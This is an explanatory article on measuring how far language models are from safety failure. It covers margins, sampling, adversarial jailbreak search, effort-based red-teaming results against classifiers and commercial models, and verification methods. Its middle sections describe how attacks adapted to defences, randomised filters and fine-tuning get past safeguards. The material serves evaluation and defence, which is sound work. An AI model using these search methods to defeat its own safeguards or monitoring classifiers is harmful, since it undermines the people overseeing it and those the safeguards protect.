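# Estimating how close a neural network's aligned behaviour is to failing, without exhaustive testing

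## What distance to failure means and how to specify it

A neural network's distance to failure is the size of the smallest change that makes it stop behaving as its developers intend. For a chatbot that refuses requests for dangerous instructions, the change might be a few different words in the request, a small shift in the numbers inside the network, or a short run of extra training. Researchers have to estimate this distance because nobody can try every change. A chatbot reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are far more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. Tests also cover only a small fraction of ordinary use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical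 evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

A language model takes in a string of tokens and computes a score, or logit, for each token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities because the software divides the logits by it before applying softmax. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and at temperature zero the software always takes the top one, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, the model can refuse a prompt one time and answer the same prompt the next.

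Developers train a model on a large amount of text and then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In refusal training, those examples pair harmful requests with refusals. This makes harmful answers less likely, but softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, so a small chance of a harmful answer usually remains.

### Defining the margin

Measuring a distance to failure requires a definition of failure. A model fails when it violates a property, which is a behaviour that must hold, such as refusing requests for dangerous instructions. Bollig (2026) observes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network. People can formalise narrower properties, for instance that small changes to a picture do not change its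 label. "Harmful answer" is as hard to formalise as "dog", so in practice researchers use a judge, which is the rule, classifier or person that decides whether an output violates the property.

The perturbation set is the collection of changes under consideration, each with a size. It might contain every way of replacing up to d tokens in a prompt, or every way of fine-tuning the model for up to k steps. The margin is then the size of the smallest change in the perturbation set after which the judge reports a violation. In symbols, for a prompt x,

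$$m(x) = \min\{\,\mathrm{size}(\delta) : \delta \in \Delta,\ J(x, M_\delta(x)) = 1\,\}$$

where Δ is the perturbation set, M_δ(x) is the model's answer once someone has applied the change δ, and J equals 1 when the judge finds a violation. If nothing in the set breaks the property, the margin is larger than any change the set contains.

The formula assumes that each prompt has one answer, which holds for greedy decoding. When the software samples its answers, the definition also needs a threshold, for example that the property fails once the chance of a violating answer exceeds 1%. Without a threshold, almost every model would have a margin of zero, because it would have some tiny chance of giving a violating answer even before being changed.

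### A case with an exact answer

For the simplest classifiers the margin takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a filter describes each request by two numbers and refuses when the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is positive. This is a linear classifier, with weights w = (3, 4) and offset b = −5. A request at the point (3, 4) scores 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, so the filter refuses it. The margin is the distance from that point to the line where the score is zero:

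$$m(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2}} = \frac{20}{5} = 4$$

The shortest path to the line is in the direction opposite the weights. It subtracts (2.4, 3.2), a change of length 4, and reaches (0.6, 0.8), where the score is exactly zero. Any further step in that direction lets the request through. A change of length r can move the score by at most 5r, so dividing the starting score of 20 by 5 shows that no change shorter than 4 can succeed in any direction, without testing each of the infinitely many possible changes.

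The margin of the same request depends on how we measure the size of a change. It is 20/7, or about 2.9, if the size is the larger of the two shifts, and 5 if the size is their sum.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this formula and shows what happens to it in a deep network. A linear score has the same slope everywhere, but a deep network's score does not. In a ReLU network, a common design, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces any negative result with zero. Each pattern of zeroed and active units gives the network a different linear formula, and n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. The boundary between good and bad outputs is therefore made of many flat pieces, and the slope at one point may not indicate where the nearest piece is.

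Computing the exact margin of such a network is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that even approximating the margin can be hard. When the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all input values, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln n for a network of n neurons, unless P = NP. These theorems concern the hardest networks, and a particular network may be easier, but Weng and colleagues note that one exact solver could take a few hours on a single input to a network with only 300 hidden neurons.

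DeepFool estimates the distance to the decision boundary by treating the network as linear at the current point. It moves to where this approximation places the boundary, recomputes the slope there, and repeats until the label changes. The total change to the input is usually small, but it isn't guaranteed to be the smallest that changes the label. Language models are harder to handle this way because words are discrete, so there is no slope to follow from one word to another.

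### The worst change, one prompt and a whole deployment

The margin concerns the worst case: someone picks the most damaging change available. It gives no information about how often an unchanged prompt goes wrong. For that, the relevant quantity is the failure probability, the chance that a model's sampled answer to one fixed prompt violates the property:

$$p(x) = P_{y \sim M(x)}\left[J(x, y) = 1\right]$$

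A single test can be a very poor guide to this probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 undisguised harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, without changing the wording, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Most of the requests had a small failure probability that a single answer could not reveal.

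A developer may care most about whether anything goes wrong across an entire deployment. If the prompts are x₁ to xₙ and the model answers each once, independently, Jones and colleagues give that chance as

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - p(x_i)\right)$$

Even a small failure probability per attempt can make failure likely over many attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if a request has a 1% failure probability, 90 independent attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one violation. If the failure probability is one in a million and there are a million queries a day, the developer should expect an average of one failure a day, with at least one on about 63% of days.

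A model can fail less often than another in ordinary use and still have a smaller margin. Suppose two models each receive the same million harmful requests every day, and the property counts as broken once the failure probability of a request passes 1%. Model A fails on each request with a probability of one in a hundred million, so ordinary use produces about one failure every hundred days. But every request contains a word that someone can replace to make the model comply, so its margin is a single token. Model B fails one time in ten thousand, or about a hundred times a day, but replacing up to five tokens never pushes a request's failure probability past 1%. Model A is the better choice for a developer concerned about the number of failures in ordinary use, but Model B is better against a determined attacker.

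Something similar happens in real models. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) describes more than 3,200 runs in which two GPT-4-series models received slightly reworded versions of prompts they had refused. Both models refused more than 94% of the time overall, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one rewording that was not refused. The models therefore look more robust when judged by the average over rewordings than by the worst rewording of each prompt.

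### Bounds and estimates

Nobody can compute the margin of a large model, so researchers look for upper and lower bounds. A successful attack gives an upper bound. If replacing six tokens breaks the property, the margin is at most six. A certificate, which is a proof that no change up to a stated size breaks the property, gives a lower bound. If a certificate covers every replacement of up to two tokens, the margin is at least three. Together, these results show that the margin is from three to six tokens, and a better attack or proof would narrow that range.

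A model's worst behaviour is at least as bad as the worst failure anyone has found. The literature states this in two ways that seem to conflict. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, say that attacks give an upper bound on robustness, while Che and colleagues say that testing gives a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour.

A better search gives a tighter upper bound. On one small network for recognising handwritten digits, DeepFool found changes averaging 20% of the size of the image. An older, slower method found changes averaging 25%, which overstates the average margin by at least a quarter.

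A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one because it gives no lower bound on the distance to failure. Chen and colleagues attacked several safeguards that randomly alter the text before checking it. Their attack could add 20 tokens, which they reasoned was enough to change a request's meaning, but the safeguards still appeared to hold more than 60% of the time. They concluded that the randomness had hampered the search and that many working attacks remained unfound. The 60% figure therefore doesn't guarantee that the safeguards hold that often.

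An estimate is a best guess at the margin, and the true margin may be larger or smaller. For example, the CLEVER score uses the statistics of extreme values to approximate the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier change its label. Weng and colleagues report that CLEVER comes close to the exact answer on networks small enough to check, but they class it as an estimate because it comes with no proof. Such a score can be very useful for ranking models, but it cannot establish that no smaller change would alter the label.

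Sampling falls in between, because it gives a bound with a stated chance of being wrong. If 300 independent answers to one prompt contain no violation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%, since a probability of 1% or more would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The bound applies only to that prompt and that judge, and doesn't cover a reworded request.

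### Four choices to fix before measuring

Many published results report an attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack produces a violating output within a stated budget. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions drawn from comparing these rates are invalid because the rates measure different things. To avoid this, a tester has to specify the property, the judge, the perturbation set and the budget in advance, though each choice leaves some cases out. For example, a complete specification might require a named model version, sampled at temperature 1, to refuse a fixed list of 300 requests even when up to five tokens in each are replaced, with a named classifier judging 10,000 answers per prompt.

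The chosen property doesn't cover other kinds of good behaviour. A model that refuses everything has the largest possible margin for refusal but is useless, so it makes sense to also check that the model still answers harmless questions. Choosing a property is less straightforward for language models than it was for image classifiers. *Position* (2025) argues that a general-purpose language model has no single well-defined task to secure, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that some robustness benchmarks even include compliance with copyright.

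The judge misses any harm it cannot recognise, and it may count harmless text as a failure. The choice of judge alone could therefore turn an alarming result into a negligible one. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model following a detailed scoring guide. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

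A perturbation set of token replacements leaves out most paraphrases, because they change nearly every word at once. It also leaves out changes to the model itself, which no certificate about prompts covers. Che and colleagues tested attacks on internal activations and on weights, and found that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning could undo leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge. A set can also be too large. If an attacker can add enough text, the new prompt may be a different, harmless request, and answering it would not be a failure.

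The budget is the amount of effort the tester allows, measured in search steps, attempts or sampled answers. It is part of the measurement and does not affect the true margin. Against one filtered model, Chen and colleagues raised their attack's success rate from 88.0% to 99.3% by increasing the budget from 100 search steps to 500. Changing the budget can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the same model, and the one that led by 32 percentage points fell 50 points behind after they changed the number of responses allowed and the layout of the search.

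Testing on a small budget nearly always makes a model look further from failure than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that defences look stronger than they are when testers rely on a fixed list of old attacks or on attackers with little computing power. One answer per prompt is too few even without an attacker. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that single-answer tests misclassify 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three answers per prompt for a benchmark and ten or more for a decision to deploy. Those numbers suit prompts on which the model's behaviour often varies between answers. A tester who simply samples answers would need tens of thousands of them to detect a failure probability of one in ten thousand.

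## Searching for the smallest input change that breaks the property

To get an upper bound on the margin, a tester needs one change that breaks the property, and guessing is a slow way to find it. Adversarial search turns the task into constrained optimization. The tester chooses a loss, a number that falls as the system gets closer to a violating answer. A program then looks for the altered prompt with the lowest loss among those within a set distance of the original:

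$$\min_{x'} L(f(x')) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x, x') \le d$$

Here x is the original prompt, x′ is the altered one, f is the whole system including any filters, D measures the size of the change and d is the limit. The judge makes a poor loss because its output is only yes or no, which doesn't show how close a failed attempt came. Testers usually use a smoother loss instead, such as how unlikely the model is to begin its answer by agreeing, and apply the judge to the finished answers. When the search succeeds, they can lower d and look for a smaller change.

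A search can mislead even in a simple case like the two-number filter from the previous section. With the filter's score as the loss, a perfect search would succeed just past the true margin of 4. Suppose the search program can change only the first number. Each unit of change then lowers the starting score of 20 by 3, so the program fails at limits of 5 and 6 and first succeeds just past 6.7. A tester who relied on it would overstate the margin by two thirds.

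A failed search on a language model leaves the same doubt about whether no change within the limit works or the program looked in the wrong places. *The Attacker Moves Second* concludes that testing cannot prove a defence robust and can only fail to prove it broken. *RAISED* (2026) applies this to its own results. It presents a way to train AI agents to resist prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in the material an agent reads. An attack program failed against the paper's own model, but the program had received no signal for telling better attempts from worse ones, so the paper does not count the failure as evidence of robustness.

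### How a weak search inflates the margin

Chen and colleagues built a search meant to avoid such faults and gave it white-box access, or full use of the internals of the model and its defences. They ran it on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 50 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. They first tested four deterministic defences, which treat the same prompt the same way every time. One is a filter that blocks improbable-looking text, and the others add safety instructions or examples of refusals to the prompt. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and defence, the model refused none of the 50 requests, and in the other it refused one.

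The judge only looked for refusal phrases, and the translation attacks in the previous section showed that this kind of judge can count a useless answer as a success. The results therefore show that the models stopped refusing, but not that all their answers would have helped someone do harm. Chen and colleagues also point out that real attackers usually have less information about a system than their search used, so the defences may still have some practical value.

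They then weakened the search in several ways to see what mattered, using Llama-3-8B with the filter. The standard version succeeded 88.0% of the time within 100 steps. Success fell to 8.0% when the search targeted only the raw model and ignored the filter, and to 9.3% when the system split the finished text into different tokens from those the search had worked on. A tester who made either mistake would have concluded that the margin exceeded the limit for more than nine requests in ten. With 500 steps, the full search failed in only one of 150 runs.

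Results also depend on the random seed. One weakened version succeeded on 4%, 42% and 82% of the requests in three runs that differed only in their seed, so a paper that reported a single run could have presented any of these figures as a measure of the model's robustness.

Weak searches have made many published defences look stronger than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and exceeded 90% on most of them by adapting its attacks to each one. One model trained to resist prompt injection had a 2% attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks and 96% under an adapted search. The paper also reports a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a subset of the tests, they collectively broke every case, while an automated search broke 69%. The comparison was uneven, because hundreds of people faced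 one program, but the program alone would have missed almost a third of the failures.

### When randomness blocks the search

Chen and colleagues had much less success against the three randomized defences mentioned in the previous section. One masks tokens, one swaps them for random tokens and one changes individual characters. With these defences, the three models still scored between 62% and 88% for robustness.

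Random alterations make it hard for a program to compare two candidate changes, because the same prompt gets a different score each time. If one candidate gets past the defence 10% of the time and another 12%, the program would have to test each about 2,000 times before the difference was twice its standard error. Chen and colleagues' search considers up to 512 candidates at each step, so one reliable step could take about a million tests. With fewer tests, the program may repeatedly discard its best candidates.

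Chen and colleagues blame the randomness because they expected 20 added tokens to get past a harm detector. This explanation is plausible, but the support for it is indirect because they did not find the missing attacks. Their example of an addition also asks the model to refuse and explain the danger, which makes the request harmless, so a detector would be right to let it through. The scores are therefore weak evidence of safety but do not prove danger. The margin could be anywhere above the few tokens that the paper's certificates cover.

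Researchers working on image classifiers had met the same problem years earlier. Attacks on images usually follow the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. Some defences made that slope useless without removing the changes that fooled the classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this effect obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, found that seven relied on the effect, and developed attacks to get around it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three causes, which are randomness, calculations that have no usable slope, and long chains of calculations that make the slope vanish or explode.

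One sign of a faulty search is that an attack without access to the model's internals succeeds where an attack with full access fails, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains. Extra information shouldn't make an attack weaker, so the fault must be in the better-informed search. Researchers came to use a checklist of five such signs, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass the checklist even when it scores well only because the search was blocked.

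### Measuring effort instead of distance

Many recent tests of large commercial models measure effort rather than distance. They report how much work it took to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this in hours of expert time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, the first took 10 minutes to break and the second more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

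The comparison partly reflects what attackers already knew, since they broke the first model with a publicly known technique but needed a new one for the second. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, calls time a "pretty rough metric". In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. A single time for the whole model would have hidden that difference.

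Counting queries gives a finer measure. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, models that monitor a chatbot's conversations and block harmful ones. The attackers sought detailed answers to eight dangerous questions, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions.

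| Classifier system | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks prompts and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 27 hours on average, for four |
| Checks each answer together with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 100 hours, for one |
| Screens first with a smaller classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None found by these attackers |

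Checking the answer together with the prompt seems to halve the rate of vulnerabilities, but two discoveries are too few to be sure. A standard 95% interval for that system runs from about 0.001 to 0.032 per thousand queries, which includes the older system's rate. The search in the last row also failed, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Testers then spent more than 1,700 hours on a later version without finding one.

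Even the number of hours spent on testing can be uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated that an earlier round of testing took between 3,241 and 7,417 hours, based on usage logs and the hours that 69 participants reported.

Models can be compared by how much it costs to find an automated attack that breaks them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collected 67 known techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and tried 1,000 random combinations on each model. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. In July 2026 it found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimated that finding one would cost $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. An experienced red-teamer then chose 500 combinations by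 hand. On Grok 4.5, 77% of these were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random combinations. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The random search had therefore greatly understated how exposed both models were to a skilled attacker.

Neither approach found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues put the cost for these models above $14,200 with 95% confidence, but this assumes the attacker draws at random from the same pool. A thousand failures imply that fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations work, so a pool of more than 100 million could still contain about 300,000 working combinations. The automated judge also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample, and the tests excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses.

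Other tests of Claude Fable 5 show how much the result depends on the attacker. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, a public bounty for breaking its hacking safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak. AISI took a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI did not complete any long malicious task, and it warned against using its testing time to measure the model's relative robustness, because the window was short and it had to adapt its methods.

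### How effort differs from distance

A small margin can take a lot of effort to find. If a request has 20 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000, there are about two million ways to replace a single token. If just one of them breaks the property, the margin is one token, but an attacker who tries them blindly will need about a million attempts on average. Another model might have a larger margin, yet an attacker could break it in minutes with a publicly known prompt that changes hundreds of tokens.

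The distance needed to break one prompt also sets a minimum for similar prompts. If a request has a margin of 4, any request one unit away has a margin of at least 3. Otherwise, someone could move to the second request and break it from there with a total change of less than 4. Effort sets no such minimum, because one discovery can make all the later ones nearly effortless. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity gives a technique the full score for discoverability once it is public. Publication can cut the effort from months to minutes without changing the model or its margin. A lower price per query would also reduce the cost in dollars without changing the model.

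Effort is still a useful measure because attackers have limited time and money. It can also cover safeguards that a count of changed tokens can't, such as account bans. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes scoring a system by the time its red team needs to break it, plus the time attackers would lose when the developer bans their accounts. A separate team estimates that delay by trying to get around the bans.

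The effort testers needed to break a model is best read as an upper bound for attackers like them. If experts broke a model in seven hours, someone with a better idea might need less time, and a novice might never succeed.

### What to record

A search result is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what access the attacker had. Testers should say whether the attacker could see the model's internals, only the scores it gives to possible outputs, or only its finished answers, and what the attacker knew about the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a search succeeded against one defence 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew its full design.

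The budget should include all the search steps, candidates per step, queries, repeated runs, expert hours and money the attacker used. The number of people matters too, because 1,000 hours from hundreds of amateurs may not match 1,000 hours from a few specialists.

Testers should also state the stopping rule. A search that stops at its first success shows how long it took to find a failure, but the change it found may be much larger than necessary. The rule for abandoning weak candidates can matter just as much. Timm and colleagues assume an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Without that check, their typical cost estimate for Grok 4.5 rises from $164 to $925, though the ranking of the models stays the same.

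Testers should report the success rate at several search budgets, because a single rate doesn't show whether a longer search would succeed more often. A rate that levels off as the budget grows is more reassuring than one that is still rising, but it can also mean that the search is stuck. Running the same search on the undefended model helps rule out a broken search, but it can't show whether the defence is blocking the search.

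## Proving that no small input change breaks the network

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no harmful input change exists, which a failed search cannot show. It passes a whole set of inputs through the network together instead of testing them one at a time. For each number in the first layer, it computes a range that must contain every value the set can produce. It uses those ranges to compute ranges for the next layer, and continues to the output. If every output in the final range satisfies the property being checked, no input in the set can violate it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the range may include outputs that no input in the set produces.

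Researchers call this bound propagation. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each number. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0.9 and 1.1. Two units both compute relu(x₁ + x₂), and the output is the first unit minus the second, which is always 0. Interval arithmetic puts the sum between 1.8 and 2.2, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so each unit also lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The lowest possible difference is 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4 and the highest is 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4. The range [−0.4, 0.4] is correct but too wide to prove that the output stays below 0.1, because interval arithmetic doesn't track that the two units are always equal.

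Such losses can build up from step to step. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15% and adds a disturbance set by an input between −ε and ε. The pair always stays within about 4.7ε of zero. But a rotated box only fits inside a larger upright box, so the intervals grow by about 20% per step. After 50 steps they extend to more than 22,000ε in each direction.

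### Recovering the lost precision

Linear relaxation keeps more information by bounding each unit with linear functions of the inputs. In the example above, both units equal x₁ + x₂ throughout the range, so the functions cancel and the verifier computes exactly 0.

It is harder when the input to a ReLU can be positive or negative. Let x₁ and x₂ range from −0.5 to 0.5 instead, so that their sum s lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic now puts the output between −1 and 1. A linear verifier encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between two straight lines:

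$$\frac{s}{2} \le \mathrm{relu}(s) \le \frac{s+1}{2}$$

The difference between the two units is at most (s + 1)/2 − s/2 = 1/2, which halves the range. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, but a slope of 0 or 1 gives no improvement here. CROWN is a widely used form of linear relaxation, and its α-CROWN version searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

Branch-and-bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. Both units are 0 when s is negative and equal s when s is positive, so the output is 0 in both cases and the proof is exact. But each unit of uncertain sign can double the number of cases, so verifiers choose their splits carefully and often run out of time.

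*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current tools do. For each question, the tools received a network, a set of inputs, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

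The high success rate partly reflects the choice of questions. Two of the networks were vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, but their designers had made them shallow and narrow, with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because transformers are hard to verify. Even small networks trained to be easy to verify can still be hard to verify in practice. One such image classifier was right on 83.5% of images, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 66.0% against pixel changes of up to 2/255 and reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 6.6%.

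A certificate's reliability also depends on the software that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Ladner and colleagues add that many verifiers model networks using exact real numbers, but computers round them, so a network very close to the boundary may not behave as proved.

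### Why transformers are harder

In a transformer, an attention head multiplies two vectors to get a score for each token, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average information from the tokens. Both vectors depend on the input, so the scores contain products of two uncertain quantities, which straight lines approximate poorly. Softmax then makes every weight depend on every score. Layer normalization causes a similar problem because it divides each number in a vector by a measure of the whole vector's spread.

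Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* how much precision a verifier can lose by treating attention weights separately. Suppose its bounds on three weights are [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Taken separately, these bounds allow the first two weights to both be 0.5, so the verifier can't prove that the first token gets the most attention. But softmax weights must sum to 1, and the lower bounds already do. The weights must therefore be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives the first token the most attention.

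*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) removes one source of this error completely. The method starts with a range for each token's score and a fixed number measuring how much attention to that token helps the property. It then finds the exact minimum of the attention-weighted average of these numbers. The paper proves that this minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its range. For 49 tokens, that leaves 2⁴⁹ combinations, or about 560 trillion. But in the worst case the least helpful tokens always have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest, so after sorting the tokens by helpfulness, the verifier needs to check only 50 combinations.

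The tests of the new method used image classifiers with a single attention block. One model told handwritten zeros from ones, using 16 patches of each image as tokens. With pixel changes of up to 0.03, standard CROWN certified 20.3% of the images the model classified correctly, and the new method certified 77.8%. With 49 patches, CROWN certified 46.5% and the new method certified 92.5%. The gains were much smaller on harder tasks. For all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, the new method raised the rate from 3.3% to 12.9%. For a fuller block that used vectors of 32 numbers and four attention heads to classify pictures of clothing, it raised the rate from 5.6% to 14.0%.

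On selected small blocks, the method took less than a tenth of a second per trial, compared with 268 to 395 seconds for branch-and-bound. The tests did not include layer normalization or deep stacks of blocks. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no method can do better if it knows only the separate score ranges, so any further gain must come from tracking how the scores change together.

### Bounds that multiply from layer to layer

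A method that needs less computation uses only the Lipschitz constant of each layer. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. The linear filter in the first section had a constant of 5, which was enough to give the exact margin. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound on the constant of the whole network. This bound is usually far too large, because it assumes that each layer's output changes in the direction the next layer magnifies most.

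Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, uses the same idea to bound the effect of replacing parts of a model. Suppose someone replaces each of a model's L blocks with a version whose output differs by at most εᵢ, and the constant of block i is Lᵢ. The final outputs then differ by at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{L-1} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{L-1} L_j$$

Andric checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and estimated constants of about 160,000 to 600,000 for five of the 22 blocks in TinyLlama, a chatbot with 1.1 billion parameters. In one experiment, Andric weakened a component of block 15, which changed that block's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final internal state by up to 42.23, so the six later blocks magnified the change about tenfold. If each of those blocks had a constant of 160,000, the formula would allow a magnification of about 10³¹. The theorem is correct,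 but with constants this large we can learn almost nothing about the model from it.

Training a model to have small constants would tighten the bound, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this damages the model by forcing attention to spread across many tokens when the task may require it to pick out one. Even with this training, the certified radii remain small.

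### What a verifier cannot learn from queries alone

All these methods use the network's weights. A black-box verifier has access only to the model's answers, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that in the worst case it has to query every token string in the input set. If it skips one, another model could give the same answers to all its queries but fail on the skipped string. The verifier could not distinguish the two models, so it could not certify either.

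With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings by 100,000, so exhaustive testing is possible only for very small sets of inputs. For a 20-token prompt under greedy decoding, a tester could try all of the roughly two million one-token replacements. If none caused a failure, this would prove that the margin for that prompt is at least two tokens. Allowing two replacements raises the number to about two trillion.

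Agarwal and colleagues conclude that practical verification needs structured sets of inputs, such as all strings that match a pattern. The verifier also needs a simplified model of the network, so that one calculation can cover many strings, because a black box could fail on any one string in the set, however short the set's description is. They propose converting a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, a machine that processes a string by moving between a limited number of states and assigns it a number. Standard algorithms can then check the automaton against a pattern.

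Converting the network into an automaton starts with a table that has a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. The automaton is also an approximation of the network, so a proof about the automaton applies to the network only if the error has a proven limit.

Interval methods work better on networks whose structure suits them. Xie and Alanwar studied small state-space models and similar recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a summary of fixed size. In some of these, each number in the summary fades without mixing with the others, so rotation does not widen the intervals. For such networks, they can certify a document that comes after any number of copies of a block of text, even if someone alters each copy differently. The computation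 required does not grow with the number of copies. With small models trained for this purpose, they could certify nearly as many documents with the added text as without it, and the models' accuracy was above 80%. The method works much less well when the added text can be any sequence of tokens from a given set. The result was then informative mainly if the set contained a single token.

### Shortening proofs by understanding the network

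A verifier might need fewer steps if it could use an explanation of how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 tiny transformers that find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. The proofs concern accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs, a broader property than a margin around one input.

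The researchers first worked out how the models operate. The attention head gives each number n about 3.4 times as much weight as n − 1, then copies whatever it attends to. The researchers used this explanation to write shorter proofs, and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

| Proof method | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
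| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation but bound related terms separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking inputs with at most three different numbers is enough because of how attention averages information. If the model is right on these simpler inputs, it must also be right on the inputs that mix them. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next step reduces the work only sixteenfold and lowers guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The last row shows the same mistake as the interval example. When two terms depend on the same number, bounding them separately lets that number take two values at once.

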